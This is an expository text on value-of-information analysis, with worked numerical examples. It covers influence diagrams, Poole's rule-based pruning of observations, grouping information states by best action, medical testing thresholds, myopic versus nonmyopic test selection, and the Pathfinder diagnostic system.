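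Some agents forget what they knew earlier. Nilsson (2013), in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, says that limited-memory influence diagrams, which allow for this, were introduced in 1999. In an example from Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, an agent sees a coin toss before its early decision, and its late decision has to match the coin without the agent seeing the coin again. If the agent can see its early decision when it makes the late one, it can use the early decision to record the coin and then copy it, for a payoff of 1. Otherwise its expected payoff is 0.5. Remembering the past decision is therefore worth 0.5, unlike in the left-or-right example. The problem isn't soluble, because the best rule for the late decision depends on how the early one recorded the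 coin. If the early decision was the opposite of the coin, the late one should reverse it.

Carey and colleagues proved that every observation in a diagram, including a remembered decision, can be valuable under some numbers if three conditions hold:

- Every decision can affect the outcome.
- Every observation is requisite by the test for one decision.
- For every decision and each observation Z it uses, the rule in use at that decision remains d-connected to the outcome (that is, not d-separated from it), even for someone who knows all the decisions and all the other observations, along with any decisions that these determine.

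The third condition is easiest to see in the coin example. Someone who knows that the late decision was "heads", and that its rule was to copy the early decision, can infer that the early decision, Z, was also "heads". This gives them evidence about the coin, and so about the outcome, that nothing else supplies.

These conditions don't cover every diagram. In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a more powerful test that can rule out some observations even when the agent forgets. The 2024 paper shows that one of the test's requirements is necessary, but leaves open whether the whole test is complete.

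The obstacle is that an agent can use its other decisions to pass information along in code. In one diagram, Carey and colleagues found numbers for which an observation raises the best expected utility from at most 10.95 to 10.99. When they added two more decisions to the diagram, the agent could reach 11 without the observation, because those two decisions together encoded the observed value while still serving their original purpose. Some other choice of numbers might still make the observation valuable, but Carey and colleagues didn't know how to find one in general.

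### Ranking observations without numbers

When the test rules out neither of two observations, the diagram can sometimes still show which is worth more. Poh and Horvitz proved that if X d-separates Y from the utility, and the decision affects neither X nor Y, then perfect information about X is worth at least as much as perfect information about Y. This is because someone who knows X can simulate Y. The same reasoning explains why the value of Howard's clairvoyant is an upper limit on the value of imperfect information.

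Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper has an example that fits this theorem. A program recommends how many calories a user should eat, which depends on how physically active the user is. A fitness tracker counts steps, and an estimate of walking distance uses only the step count:

physical activity → step count → estimated distance

Knowing the activity is therefore worth at least as much as knowing the step count, which is worth at least as much as knowing the estimated distance. Suppose, for example, that activity is equally likely to be high or low, that the step count matches it 90% of the time, and that the estimate matches the step count 90% of the time. If the program earns 1 for a recommendation that suits the activity and 0 otherwise, then observing only the activity is worth 0.5, only the step count 0.4, and only the estimate 0.32. The estimate adds no value if the program already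 has the step count.

If the ranking shows that X is worth at least as much as Y, and X costs less, an analyst who can buy only one of them should choose X and need not calculate the value of either. If the analyst does calculate the value of X, it is also an upper limit on the value of Y.

Often the diagram doesn't determine how two observations rank in value. In Poh and Horvitz's example with seven chance variables, it settles only six of the 21 comparisons, and the rest require numbers. Numbers are also needed to find an observation that matters only for some values of another variable, because an arrow doesn't show which values the dependence holds for.

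## A choice with three sensors: observations that matter only in some circumstances

Unlike the arrows of an influence diagram, if-then rules can record that one variable affects another only in some circumstances. *Exploiting the Rule Structure for Decision Making within the Independent Choice Logic* (Poole, 2013, dating from 1995) shows how a decision maker can use such rules to find the best policy without working through every information state.

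In the fire problem, the smoke observation mattered only if the agent had checked for smoke. This is a simple case of contextual independence. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) defines a context as an assignment of values to some of the variables. Two other variables are independent in that context if, given those values, neither provides information about the other, even if they are related in other contexts. The paper traces the idea to work on influence diagrams by Smith and colleagues in 1993.

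### Alternatives, rules and explanations

In the independent choice logic, all uncertainty comes from alternatives. An alternative is a set of possibilities of which exactly one comes true, like the two sides of a coin. Nature controls some alternatives, which are independent of one another and have a probability for each possibility. The agent controls the others, which are its decisions. Given the possibilities that come true, fixed rules determine everything else, including what the sensors show and how good the result is.

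This can represent a noisy sensor, for example one that detects 80% of the cases in which some condition *b* is positive. Poole gives the sensor two alternatives of its own, one for when *b* is positive, with "true positive" at 0.8 and "false negative" at 0.2, and another for when *b* is negative, with "false positive" at 0.1 and "true negative" at 0.9. One rule makes the sensor read positive if *b* is positive and "true positive" comes up, and another does so if *b* is negative and "false positive" comes up.

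An explanation of a result is a set of possibilities, at most one from each alternative, that guarantees the result under the rules. A positive reading has two explanations:

- *b* is positive, and the sensor gives a true positive.
- *b* is negative, and the sensor gives a false positive.

These two explanations form a covering set, because the reading can't be positive unless one of them holds. An explanation leaves out every alternative that makes no difference to the result, so a short list of explanations can represent a very large number of complete descriptions of the world.

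### From sixteen information states to four rules

Poole starts with an artificial problem in which the agent sees everything that affects the payoff. The agent chooses between actions d₁ and d₂ and has four observations, *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*. Each observation has two possible values, so there are 16 information states. A diagram is enough to show that *b* has no influence on the payoff, and ignoring *b* leaves eight states.

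The rules for the payoff mention fewer circumstances still. If *a* has its first value, for instance, d₁ pays 7 whatever the other observations are. Together, the rules give these payoffs:

| Circumstances | d₁ | d₂ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, e₁ | 7 | 3 | d₁ |
| a₁, e₂ | 7 | 5 | d₁ |
| a₂, e₁, c₁ | 7 | 4 | d₁ |
| a₂, e₁, c₂ | 5 | 6 | d₂ |
| a₂, e₂, c₁ | 7 | 9 | d₂ |
| a₂, e₂, c₂ | 4 | 4 | either |

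The last row comes from a single rule that doesn't mention the action, so the agent can set it aside. The procedure that handles the rest, *optimize*, works on entries that each consist of an action, the circumstances in which it applies, and its payoff. It repeats two steps:

1. Delete an entry if another one applies whenever it does and pays at least as much.
2. If two remaining entries recommend different actions and can both apply, but pay different amounts, split the one with the lower payoff on an observation that the other mentions.

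Here the first step removes both entries for d₂ under a₁, because d₁ yields 7 there regardless of *e*. It also removes d₂ under a₂, e₁, c₁ and d₁ under a₂, e₁, c₂. One conflict is left, because d₁ yields 7 whenever a₂ and c₁ hold, but d₂ yields 9 if e₂ holds as well. The procedure splits the d₁ entry on *e* and deletes the e₂ half, where d₂ is better.

The simplified policy has four rules: do d₁ if a₁; do d₁ if a₂, e₁ and c₁; do d₂ if a₂, e₁ and c₂; and do d₂ if a₂, e₂ and c₁. If a₂, e₂ and c₂, the choice makes no difference. The first rule covers eight of the original 16 information states, and in those states the agent needs to observe only *a*.

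### Three actions and three observations

The second problem is harder because the agent sees only evidence about what matters. There are two hidden quantities, again called *a* and *b*. The first is high with probability 0.5, medium with probability 0.3 and low with probability 0.2. The second is positive with probability 0.7 and negative with probability 0.3. The agent's three actions have these payoffs:

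| Action | *a* high | *a* medium | *a* low |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| d(1) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| d(2), if *b* is positive | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| d(2), if *b* is negative | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Before acting, the agent knows three things. The first is *bs*, the noisy reading of *b* described above. The second is *ta*, the setting of a sensor for *a*, which can be high or low. The agent chooses this setting at the start, with no information, and remembers it. The third is *as*, the sensor's reading, which is positive exactly when *a* matches the setting.

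The three observations give eight information states, so a full case analysis of the three actions requires 24 expected utilities. A diagram can't reduce this number, because both readings are evidence about the payoff and the setting is needed to interpret *as*.

### Which observations bear on which action

Poole's test for relevance checks, without using probabilities, whether the explanations of an observation and the explanations of a payoff have any alternatives in common. If they have none, the two sets of explanations are autonomous. The observation and the payoff are then independent because nature settles each alternative separately, just as the scores of different dice are independent.

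Which observations may be relevant depends on the action. The payoff of d(0) is always 4, so every observation is irrelevant to it. The payoff of d(1) depends only on *a*, and the explanations of *bs* involve only *b* and the sensor's errors, so *bs* is irrelevant to d(1). Both *as* and *bs* share an alternative with the payoff of d(2), so both may be relevant to it.

The *expand* procedure turns this into a list of partial plans. Each plan contains an action, the observations considered so far, a payoff, and the explanations of how that payoff and those observations could occur together. The procedure starts with no observations and splits a plan only on an observation that fails the test.

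The plan for getting 10 from d(1) has the explanation that *a* is high. The setting *ta* is autonomous of this at first, since it has no effect on *a*. The reading *as* is not, so the procedure splits on it. If *a* is high, a positive reading requires the high setting and a negative one requires the low setting. The setting now appears in the explanations, so the procedure has to split on *ta* as well. This produces two plans, one for a positive reading with a high setting and one for a negative reading with a low setting. The remaining observation, *bs*, still shares nothing with either plan.

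At this point a plan is observation full, meaning that every observation either appears in it or is autonomous of its explanations. The agent can then ignore the remaining observations, even as a group, because if none of them depends on the plan's alternatives, no combination of them does. This is safer than discarding each observation that is worthless on its own. In the example of the friend's coded message, the test would keep the message because it depends on the weather, and would also keep the coin once the coin had entered the explanations.

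The definition needs a qualification. An observation is safe to ignore for an action only if none of the action's plans for the same circumstances depends on it. In Poole's example, the plan for getting 3 from d(1) requires *a* to be medium, which always gives a negative reading. This plan is observation full without *ta*. But after a negative reading, the chance that *a* is medium is 0.6 with the high setting and 0.375 with the low one. The setting still matters because it affects how likely the other payoffs are.

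The next procedure, *expectation*, handles this. It splits the plans for each action until they distinguish the same circumstances, then averages the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of their explanations. In this problem it produces one expected utility for d(0), four for d(1) and eight for d(2), a total of 13 instead of 24.

### The best policy

Poole does not carry the example through to a policy, but the remaining arithmetic is short. These are the 13 expected utilities, with the single value for d(0) repeated in each row:

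| *ta* | *as* | d(0) | d(1) | d(2) if *bs* is positive | d(2) if *bs* is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | positive | 4 | 10 | 2.31 | 5.95 |
| high | negative | 4 | 1.80 | 6.67 | 7.52 |
| low | positive | 4 | 0 | 8.95 | 8.34 |
| low | negative | 4 | 7.38 | 3.37 | 6.34 |

For the top right entry, a negative reading on *bs* leaves a 34% chance that *b* is positive. Since *a* is high, d(2) yields 2 if *b* is positive and 8 otherwise, an average of 5.95.

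The agent now applies *optimize* to these numbers. With the high setting, it should choose d(1) after a positive reading and d(2) after a negative one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.02 = 8.51. With the low setting, the actions are reversed and the expected utility is 7.64.

Poole replaces the last decision with its optimal policy and solves the earlier decision in the same way. Here the earlier decision is a choice between 8.51 and 7.64, so the agent should set the sensor to high. The agent can work backwards like this only if it can see every earlier decision that affects the last one's payoff.

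The value of each observation follows by leaving some of them out:

| The agent sees | Best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | always d(1) | 5.90 |
| *bs* | d(2) if *bs* is negative, otherwise d(1) | 6.24 |
| *as*, low setting | d(2) if *as* is positive, otherwise d(1) | 7.64 |
| *as*, high setting | d(1) if *as* is positive, otherwise d(2) | 8.51 |
| *as*, high setting, and *bs* | d(1) if *as* is positive, otherwise d(2) | 8.51 |

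### A sensor that is relevant and still useless

On its own, *bs* is worth about 0.34. Once the agent sees *as*, *bs* is worth nothing at either setting, because in each row of the table of 13 expected utilities the same action is best for both readings of *bs*. The test of autonomy still correctly classifies *bs* as relevant to d(2), because *bs* can change the expected utility of d(2) without changing the best action. After a negative reading on *as* with the high setting, for example, the expected utility of d(2) is 6.67 or 7.52 depending on *bs*, but the best action is the same because the next best has an expected utility of only 4.

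Testing for autonomy therefore finds observations that are unrelated to an action's payoff. Finding those that are related to it but never change the choice requires checking for dominance between actions. The autonomy test is safe, but it misses this second kind because it ignores how large the payoffs are.

With the high setting, dominance also determines the best decision without probabilities. If *as* is positive, *a* must be high, so d(1) yields 10 and the other decisions yield at most 8. If *as* is negative, *a* is medium or low, so d(2) yields at least 5, d(0) yields 4 and d(1) yields at most 3. The sensor for *b* would be useless here even if it never made a mistake. The agent's expected value, 8.51, is the same as if it saw both *a* and *b* exactly.

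With the low setting, the conclusion is more fragile. After a negative reading, d(1) has an expected utility of 7.38, while d(2) would have a utility of 8 if *b* were certainly negative. Observing *b* perfectly would be worth 0.15. The actual sensor misses 20% of positive cases, so a negative reading leaves too much doubt to choose d(2). If the sensor missed fewer than about 5.7%, a negative reading would make d(2) the better choice, and *bs* would have some value.

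An agent can also save work by checking for dominance early. Poole suggests removing dominated plans while *expand* is still running, and calculating explanations only as far as needed to identify them. In this problem, an agent that has split on *as* and *ta* can settle three of the four rows by comparing payoffs, so it needs *bs* only in the row with the low setting and a negative reading. The version without early pruning splits d(2) on *bs* everywhere. Because *optimize* never merges cases, this version returns six rules, four of which mention *bs*, when four rules without *bs* would be enough.

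The autonomy test also fails to discard some useless observations. If the agent could see *b* itself as well as the noisy reading *bs*, the reading would add nothing. The diagram test from the university example would discard it, but the autonomy test would keep it, because the explanations of the payoff and of the reading both include *b*, even though its value is already known. It would be better to use the diagram first and the rules afterwards.

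The test's result also depends on how the rules are written. Poole (1998), in *Abducing through Negation as Failure*, gives an example in which exactly one of A and B is true. One rule makes D true if A and C are true, and the other makes D true if B and C are true. So D is true exactly when C is, but each of its two explanations includes either A or B. The test would therefore treat an observation of whether A or B is true as relevant, but would discard it if the two rules were replaced by the equivalent rule "D if C".

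A better test probably would not remove every blind spot either. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies the problem of deciding whether a system can do without one of its inputs and still have the same best actions in every case. If a compact formula or circuit gives the payoffs, this problem is coNP-complete, so a fast method that always solved it correctly would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

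A variant of the construction in the proof shows why it is hard to tell whether an observation can be ignored. Suppose one action pays 1 if an observation X is 0. If X is 1, it pays 1 when a logical formula is true of the other observations and 0 when it is false. A second action always pays 1/2. The agent can ignore X without loss exactly when the formula is true for every combination of the other observations, and checking this is coNP-complete. So unless P = NP, any fast test that never discards a valuable observation must sometimes keep a useless one.

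### How the order of expansion affects the saving

The *expand* procedure gives a correct answer whichever relevant observation it splits on first, but that choice can greatly affect the number of cases. Suppose a courier deciding whether to cross a bridge can observe the time of day, the traffic and the wind, each with two values. Only traffic matters in the morning, and only wind matters in the afternoon.

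If the courier starts with the time of day, there are four cases: morning with or without heavy traffic, and afternoon with or without strong wind. Starting with the traffic and then checking the time gives six, because it also splits the afternoon cases by traffic, which doesn't matter then. Checking both traffic and wind before the time gives all eight.

The difference grows quickly with the number of places. If there were ten places, each with its own yes-or-no hazard that matters nowhere else, an agent that checked its location first would need 20 cases, while one that checked it last would need 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240.

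Poole advises splitting first on the observation that gives the most information. The courier's problem suggests splitting first on the observation that determines which others are relevant. The time of day does this, even though it may give no information about whether the bridge is a good idea. The test of autonomy sometimes restricts the order too. In the three-sensor problem, *ta* can't come before *as*, because the setting has no bearing on the payoff until there is a reading to interpret.

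For some problems, no order helps. In the worst case, *expand* produces a plan for every action in every information state, and *optimize* has to split on every observation, which amounts to full case analysis. This can happen when the payoff is the sum of many small contributions. If it counts how many of 20 independent conditions hold, a payoff of 10 alone has 184,756 explanations. The 1995 paper supports its method with the two small examples and reports no running times, so it shows that large savings are possible but not how common they are.

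### Grouping observation values by the action they call for

Several papers from 2026 address the same problem by starting with every information state separate and examining which ones the decision maker can merge, rather than which observations to split on.

Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, proves that grouping two states together leaves decisions unchanged exactly when both states have the same best action, with ties broken by a fixed rule. The coarsest such grouping has one group for each action that is best in some state. Walsh presents this as a version of a familiar idea in decision theory. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, build a theory of communication on the same grouping, which they call the isoteleia mapping. A sender who cares only about the receiver's choice doesn't need to distinguish messages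 that lead to the same action. In the problem with 16 information states, a full report takes four yes-or-no answers, but reporting the best action takes only one.

The grouping explains why the high setting works so well in the three-sensor problem. An agent that knew *a* should choose d(1) when *a* is high and d(2) when it is medium or low. The high setting separates the values of *a* in the same way, so its reading is as useful as knowing *a*. The low setting groups medium and high values together, although they call for different actions.

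Walsh also gives the loss from merging states that don't belong together:

loss from a group = Σ P(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

The index s runs over the states in the group, and u(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in state s. This is the formula for the value of information, applied inside one group. For medium and high values of *a*, the first term is 0.3 × 5.9 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.77. The best single action is d(1), which gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.90. The loss is 0.87, the difference between 8.51 and 7.64. The losses of separate groups add up, so a decision maker who accepts a small total loss can keep merging until the sum reaches that limit.

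A summary statistic can hide the difference between states that call for different actions. In Walsh's example, a system is 90% confident of a finding in two situations. In one, the evidence has a clean source, and acting on it is worth 0.50 while checking it first is worth 0.35. In the other, the source is fragile, and acting is worth −0.10 while checking is still worth 0.35. An agent that sees only "90%" has to treat both alike. If the two are equally common, it should always check, which yields 0.075 less on average than choosing the better action in each situation.

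The loss can also be very small. In two tests in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), the best policy based on a limited observation has only about 0.1% more risk than the best policy based on the full state.

#### Ties

When several actions are equally good, there can be more than one way to merge information states. In the problem with 16 information states, the agent is indifferent if a₂, e₂ and c₂ hold. It can group that case with the states that favor either action, which leaves two groups. Simas uses a stricter standard, which requires a third group because the remaining information must identify every action that ties for best.

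*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) shows how the looser standard can reduce the number of observations an agent must tell apart. An agent starts on a random square of a three-by-three grid and has to reach one corner. On four squares, moving right and moving down are equally good. On two others only down is best, and on the last two only right is. An agent that can tell these three groups apart needs 2.25 moves on average, the fewest possible. It does equally well with two groups if the four squares where either move works are grouped with the two where it should move down.

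All the squares in a merged group must share at least one best action, and checking them in pairs isn't enough. The flexible squares share an action with each of the other two groups, but no action is best in all three. When the agent can distinguish too few groups for an optimal plan, Zvizdenco and colleagues' method can miss a workable grouping because it never separates squares that have the same set of best actions.

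#### Dropping a whole sensor

Removing a sensor is more restrictive than merging states freely, because it merges every pair of states that differ only in that sensor's reading. Simas gives the example of a vehicle controller with two hazard sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and three actions. The four combinations are equally likely:

| Sensor readings | Brake | Steer | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
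| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Without the second sensor, the controller can't distinguish the first two rows, so its best choice is to brake in both, and its expected utility falls from 3.5 to 3. The second sensor matters only when the first reads 0, so a controller that starts with the first sensor can skip the second sensor half the time.

Now suppose the two sensors always agree, so that only the first and last rows occur. Either sensor alone is enough to choose between braking and continuing. Each adds nothing if the controller has the other, so the controller can drop either one but not both. Simas proves that if every combination of readings can occur, exactly one smallest set of inputs preserves all the best actions, so a choice of which sensor to keep arises only when some combinations are impossible.

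Deciding from past records which observations are redundant is therefore risky, because a combination that hasn't occurred yet may still be possible. Simas tested a program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the program's answers on 510 images it had not seen in training, but 15 were needed to reproduce them for every possible combination of block values. Some of those combinations look nothing like handwriting, so requiring 15 may be too strict for a program that only ever reads digits.

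A more basic limitation of grouping states by best action is that the decision maker must first find the best action in each state, which requires the case analysis that pruning is supposed to avoid. Grouping makes a finished policy easier to store and follow, while the rules in the independent choice logic can reduce the work of finding one.

A grouping is also specific to one decision and one set of payoffs. Wang points out that a summary can support the right action now and still leave out distinctions that matter later. In the three-sensor problem, raising the payoff of d(0) from 4 to 6 would make d(0) the best action when *a* is medium. Medium and low values would no longer belong in the same group, and the high setting would no longer be quite as good as seeing *a* itself.

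## Testing a patient: when the next test cannot change the treatment

Information states are easiest to group by the action they call for when there are two actions and one yes-or-no unknown. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a possible disease can sum up everything observed so far as the probability of disease. Treatment is the better choice above some threshold, like the walker's 0.7 for leaving the umbrella. A test can help only if at least one of its possible results would move the probability across that threshold.

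### The treatment threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and C the harm of treating one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. The threshold is therefore

p* = C / (C + B)

The threshold for treating is low when the treatment is mild and the disease is serious. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) gives the example of a patient with a 0.001 chance of syphilis, who may reasonably choose antibiotics. It also describes a patient who probably has mononucleosis, a benign infection, but has a 0.1 chance of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer whose treatment is likely to cause sterility. Patients in that position can disagree about whether a 0.1 chance is enough to justify treatment.

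In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) extended the treatment threshold to testing by deriving two further probabilities of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth doing only when the probability of disease is between the two.

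Where these limits fall depends on the test's sensitivity Se, which is the share of sick patients who test positive, and its specificity Sp, which is the share of healthy patients who test negative. If t is the cost and harm of the test itself, then in the form given by Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, the limits are:

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp)C + t] / [(1 − Sp)C + Se·B]

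test-treatment threshold = [Sp·C − t] / [Sp·C + (1 − Se)B]

Suppose B and C are both 1, so the treatment threshold is 0.5, and the test is right 75% of the time in sick and healthy patients alike. If the test is free, the limits are 0.25 and 0.75. If it costs 0.05, they narrow to 0.30 and 0.70, and at a cost of 0.25 they meet at 0.5, so no patient gains from the test. Before costs, the test is worth most, 0.25, to a patient exactly at the treatment threshold, and nothing to a patient whose probability of being sick is 0.2.

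When there are several possible diseases or treatments, the single threshold becomes a set of regions, one for each best action. A test has value only if different results can put the patient in different regions. Allenbrand's *DECIDE-Lab* (2026) gives an illustrative case of suspected heart attack, in which repeating a test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, is worth most for patients at intermediate risk because another result can change their treatment. Allenbrand works for the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics.

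### Two tests that are worthless one at a time

A patient has a 0.2 probability of disease. The doctor treats if the probability is above 0.5, and a correct choice scores 1 while a wrong one scores 0. Without a test, the doctor doesn't treat, and the expected score is 0.8. The doctor can use two tests, each correct 75% of the time, with independent errors.

| Results | How often | Probability of disease | Best action |
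|---|---|---|---|
| one positive | 0.35 | 0.43 | don't treat |
| one negative | 0.65 | 0.08 | don't treat |
| two positive | 0.1625 | 0.69 | treat |
| one of each | 0.375 | 0.20 | don't treat |
| two negative | 0.4625 | 0.03 | don't treat |

Neither result of a single test changes the treatment, so each test alone is worth 0, like each of the walker's weak forecasts. Two positive results do change it. Of all patients, 0.2 × 0.75² = 11.25% are sick and test positive twice, and 0.8 × 0.25² = 5% are healthy and test positive twice. Treating after two positives gains 0.1125 and loses 0.05, so the pair is worth 0.0625.

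The doctor need not order both tests at once. If the first is negative, even a positive second test only brings the probability back to 0.2, so there is no reason to do it. The best plan is a conditional plan, in which each step depends on the results so far. The doctor does the first test, does the second only if the first is positive, and treats only if both are positive. The first test is positive 35% of the time, so the plan uses 1.35 tests on average. It is worthwhile if each test costs less than 0.0625 / 1.35, or about 0.046. Ordering both tests at the start is worthwhile only if each costs less than 0.031.

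Böttcher and Felder show that under this rule the order of the tests affects only the expected cost, because the doctor treats the same patients either way. If one test costs 0.01 and the other 0.05, starting with the cheaper one costs 0.0275 on average and leaves a net gain of 0.035. Starting with the more expensive one costs 0.0535 on average and leaves 0.009. If the tests cost the same, the doctor should start with the one that comes back positive less often. Böttcher and Felder applied their formulas to prostate cancer, colorectal cancer and coronary artery disease, using accuracy and cost figures like those in published studies. They found that the best tests and the best order depended on both the patient's probability of disease and the balance of benefit and harm from treatment.

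Their formulas, like the example, assume that the tests make independent errors, but Böttcher and Felder acknowledge that real results may be correlated. In the example, suppose the second test repeats the first one's result some fraction r of the time and is independent otherwise. The pair is then worth 0.0625 − 0.1125r, which reaches zero when r is about 0.56. Above that value, two positives no longer justify treatment.

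### Why judging one test at a time stops too early

A doctor following a myopic procedure values each test as if they had to act right after it. They run the test with the highest value after costs, look at the result, and repeat this until no test is worth its cost. In the example, the doctor stops at once because each test has a cost but is worth 0 by this measure. The patient goes untreated, and the doctor misses a plan worth up to 0.0625.

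The myopic procedure values each test as if the doctor must act immediately afterwards, but then allows more tests. If a test is worth its cost under that assumption, it is still worth doing when the doctor may also continue, so the procedure never tests when it would be better to stop. However, it can stop when it would be better to test, and it can choose the wrong test to start with.

Known guarantees for choosing observations one at a time generally require each extra observation to add less value than the one before, but here the second test adds all the value. For the same reason, a game program that values each calculation as if it were its last can stop calculating too soon.

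It is less clear how often this does harm in medicine. Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett, who introduced the myopic approximation in 1968, found that it didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of their program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. A single strong finding may often settle such cases. The approximation should do worse when every observation is weak. Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, studied Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers vote on the shapes of galaxies and each galaxy receives 44 votes on average. One vote may have little or no effect on the best answer, so a myopic procedure stops before it has collected enough votes to change that answer. Valancius, Lennon and Oliva (2023), in *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition*, make the same criticism of greedy programs trained to choose which feature of a patient to measure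 next.

### Adding up many weak tests

Considering every sequence of tests would avoid the problem, but the number of sequences grows exponentially. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, proposed a compromise. Their method first looks for a single test that is worth its cost. If there is none, it does the following:

1. Rank the tests by their value after costs.
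2. Calculate the value of the first two together, then the first three, and so on, subtracting the cost of each whole group.
3. If any group is worth its cost, do the first test on the list, then start again with the new probability of disease.

With n tests, this means valuing at most n groups. A large group still has too many combinations of results to go through one by one, so the method uses weights of evidence. The weight of a result is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in a sick patient to its probability in a healthy one, and the weights of independent tests add. In the example, a positive result has weight ln 3 = 1.10 and a negative one −1.10. Raising the probability from 0.2 to the threshold of 0.5 takes a total weight of ln 4 = 1.39, so one positive result is not enough but two are.

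The total weight of a large group of tests approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), by the central limit theorem. The means and variances of the individual weights add, so the method needs only those two sums for sick patients and two more for healthy ones. For the ten tests in the example, the total has a mean of 5.49 in sick patients and −5.49 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 3.01 in both. The chance that the total exceeds 1.39 is then about 91% for the sick and 1.1% for the healthy, so the value of all ten tests is roughly 0.2 × 0.914 − 0.8 × 0.011 = 0.174.

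| Tests done together | Combinations of results | Exact value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.107 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.169 | 0.174 |

The approximation is poor for a single test, giving it a positive value when it is worthless, but Heckerman and colleagues recommend exact sums for small groups anyway. With four tests, the error is about 2%.

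The method assumes that there are two states, such as disease and no disease, and two actions. It also assumes that the tests are independent once the true state is known, and that paying for a test doesn't alter the decision maker's attitude to risk, as with the exponential utility in Howard's bidding problem. Heckerman and colleagues show how to relax some of these assumptions. Tests can have more than two results. A result that occurs only in sick patients has infinite weight, so the method handles it as a separate case. If tests depend on each other only within small groups, the method can treat each group as one test with many results. Extending the method to many diseases is harder. Heckerman and colleagues suggest reducing them to a question such as "benign or malignant?", but this discards distinctions that matter to the patient and creates new dependencies between the tests.

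The method has two weaknesses even when its assumptions hold. First, it subtracts the cost of the whole group of tests, although the doctor may stop partway. If each of the two tests in the example costs 0.04, the method compares the group's value of 0.0625 with its cost of 0.08 and stops, but the conditional plan costs 0.054 on average and is worth doing. Second, when no test has value alone, the method ranks the tests by cost only. A coin toss costing 0.001 would then rank ahead of the two real tests. If those cost 0.02 each, the group of three would be worth its cost, and the method would recommend tossing the coin first.

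The 1991 paper reports no experiment, but states a hope that others will compare the method with myopic analysis. The journal version by Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1993), under the same title, reports that computation grows linearly with the number of tests and that the method improved on the myopic approach in "a simple application". This shows that the method can help, but not how often. Kamar and Horvitz object that many real problems violate the independence assumptions. They use simulation instead. Each run collects every remaining observation, draws a true answer at the end, and uses it to score the option of stopping at each earlier point. This method outperformed other simulation methods on Galaxy Zoo and artificial data.

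### How Pathfinder chose its next question

Pathfinder, a program that researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began building in 1983, helped pathologists diagnose diseases from microscope slides of lymph nodes. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes how it worked. The pathologist entered whatever features stood out, and the program calculated the probability of each disease. On request, it listed the features most worth checking next.

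Pathfinder ranked features by their value after costs, assuming that the pathologist would make a diagnosis after checking one more feature. If no feature had a positive net value, it advised the pathologist to stop and make a diagnosis. This is the same myopic procedure that fails in the two-test example.

In one consultation, a pathologist reported that follicles (round clusters of cells) filled more than 90% of the section, lay back to back and showed prominent polarity. Pathfinder recommended looking for monocytoid cells, mainly because they help distinguish the early phase of AIDS from a benign overgrowth of follicles. They were prominent, which left early AIDS as the only disease consistent with all four observations.

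The calculation needed a utility for each combination of true disease and diagnosis. Bharat Nathwani, the project's pathology expert, supplied them by imagining himself as the patient. The unit was the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which Nathwani valued at $20. An outcome he would pay $100 to avoid, such as taking antibiotics for two weeks, would therefore count as 5 micromorts.

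Real patients have other preferences, and the best diagnosis changed noticeably with the utilities, so the developers let Pathfinder recommend questions but not a diagnosis. In an informal check, they replaced the utilities with a crude table that scored 1 for correctly distinguishing benign from malignant and 0 otherwise, and the program often recommended similar features. They recognised that the myopic approximation could make a user stop too soon, but had not tested this in Pathfinder. They relied on Gorry and Barnett's result and on Nathwani, who was almost always impressed by the questions.

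### What the evaluations measured

Heckerman and Nathwani compared two versions of Pathfinder on 53 cases. The first treated features as independent once the disease was known. The second represented dependencies among them. In some diseases, for example, abundant follicles make damage to the nearby sinuses much more likely. A pathologist who was not a lymph-node specialist entered the features, and Nathwani then gave his own probabilities based on the same list of features. The best diagnosis under his probabilities matched the first version's in 47 cases and the second's in 50.

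The few disagreements mattered far more in the first version. Its average loss to the patient, compared with Nathwani's diagnosis, was 340 micromorts a case, against 16 for the second. Averaged over the disagreements alone, the loss was about 3,000 micromorts for the first version and about 280 for the second. At $20 per micromort, the second version was worth about $6,500 more per case, and it took roughly 40 extra hours to build. But the difference comes from a handful of cases, and the paper's test gave an 8% chance that a difference at least as large would arise by luck.

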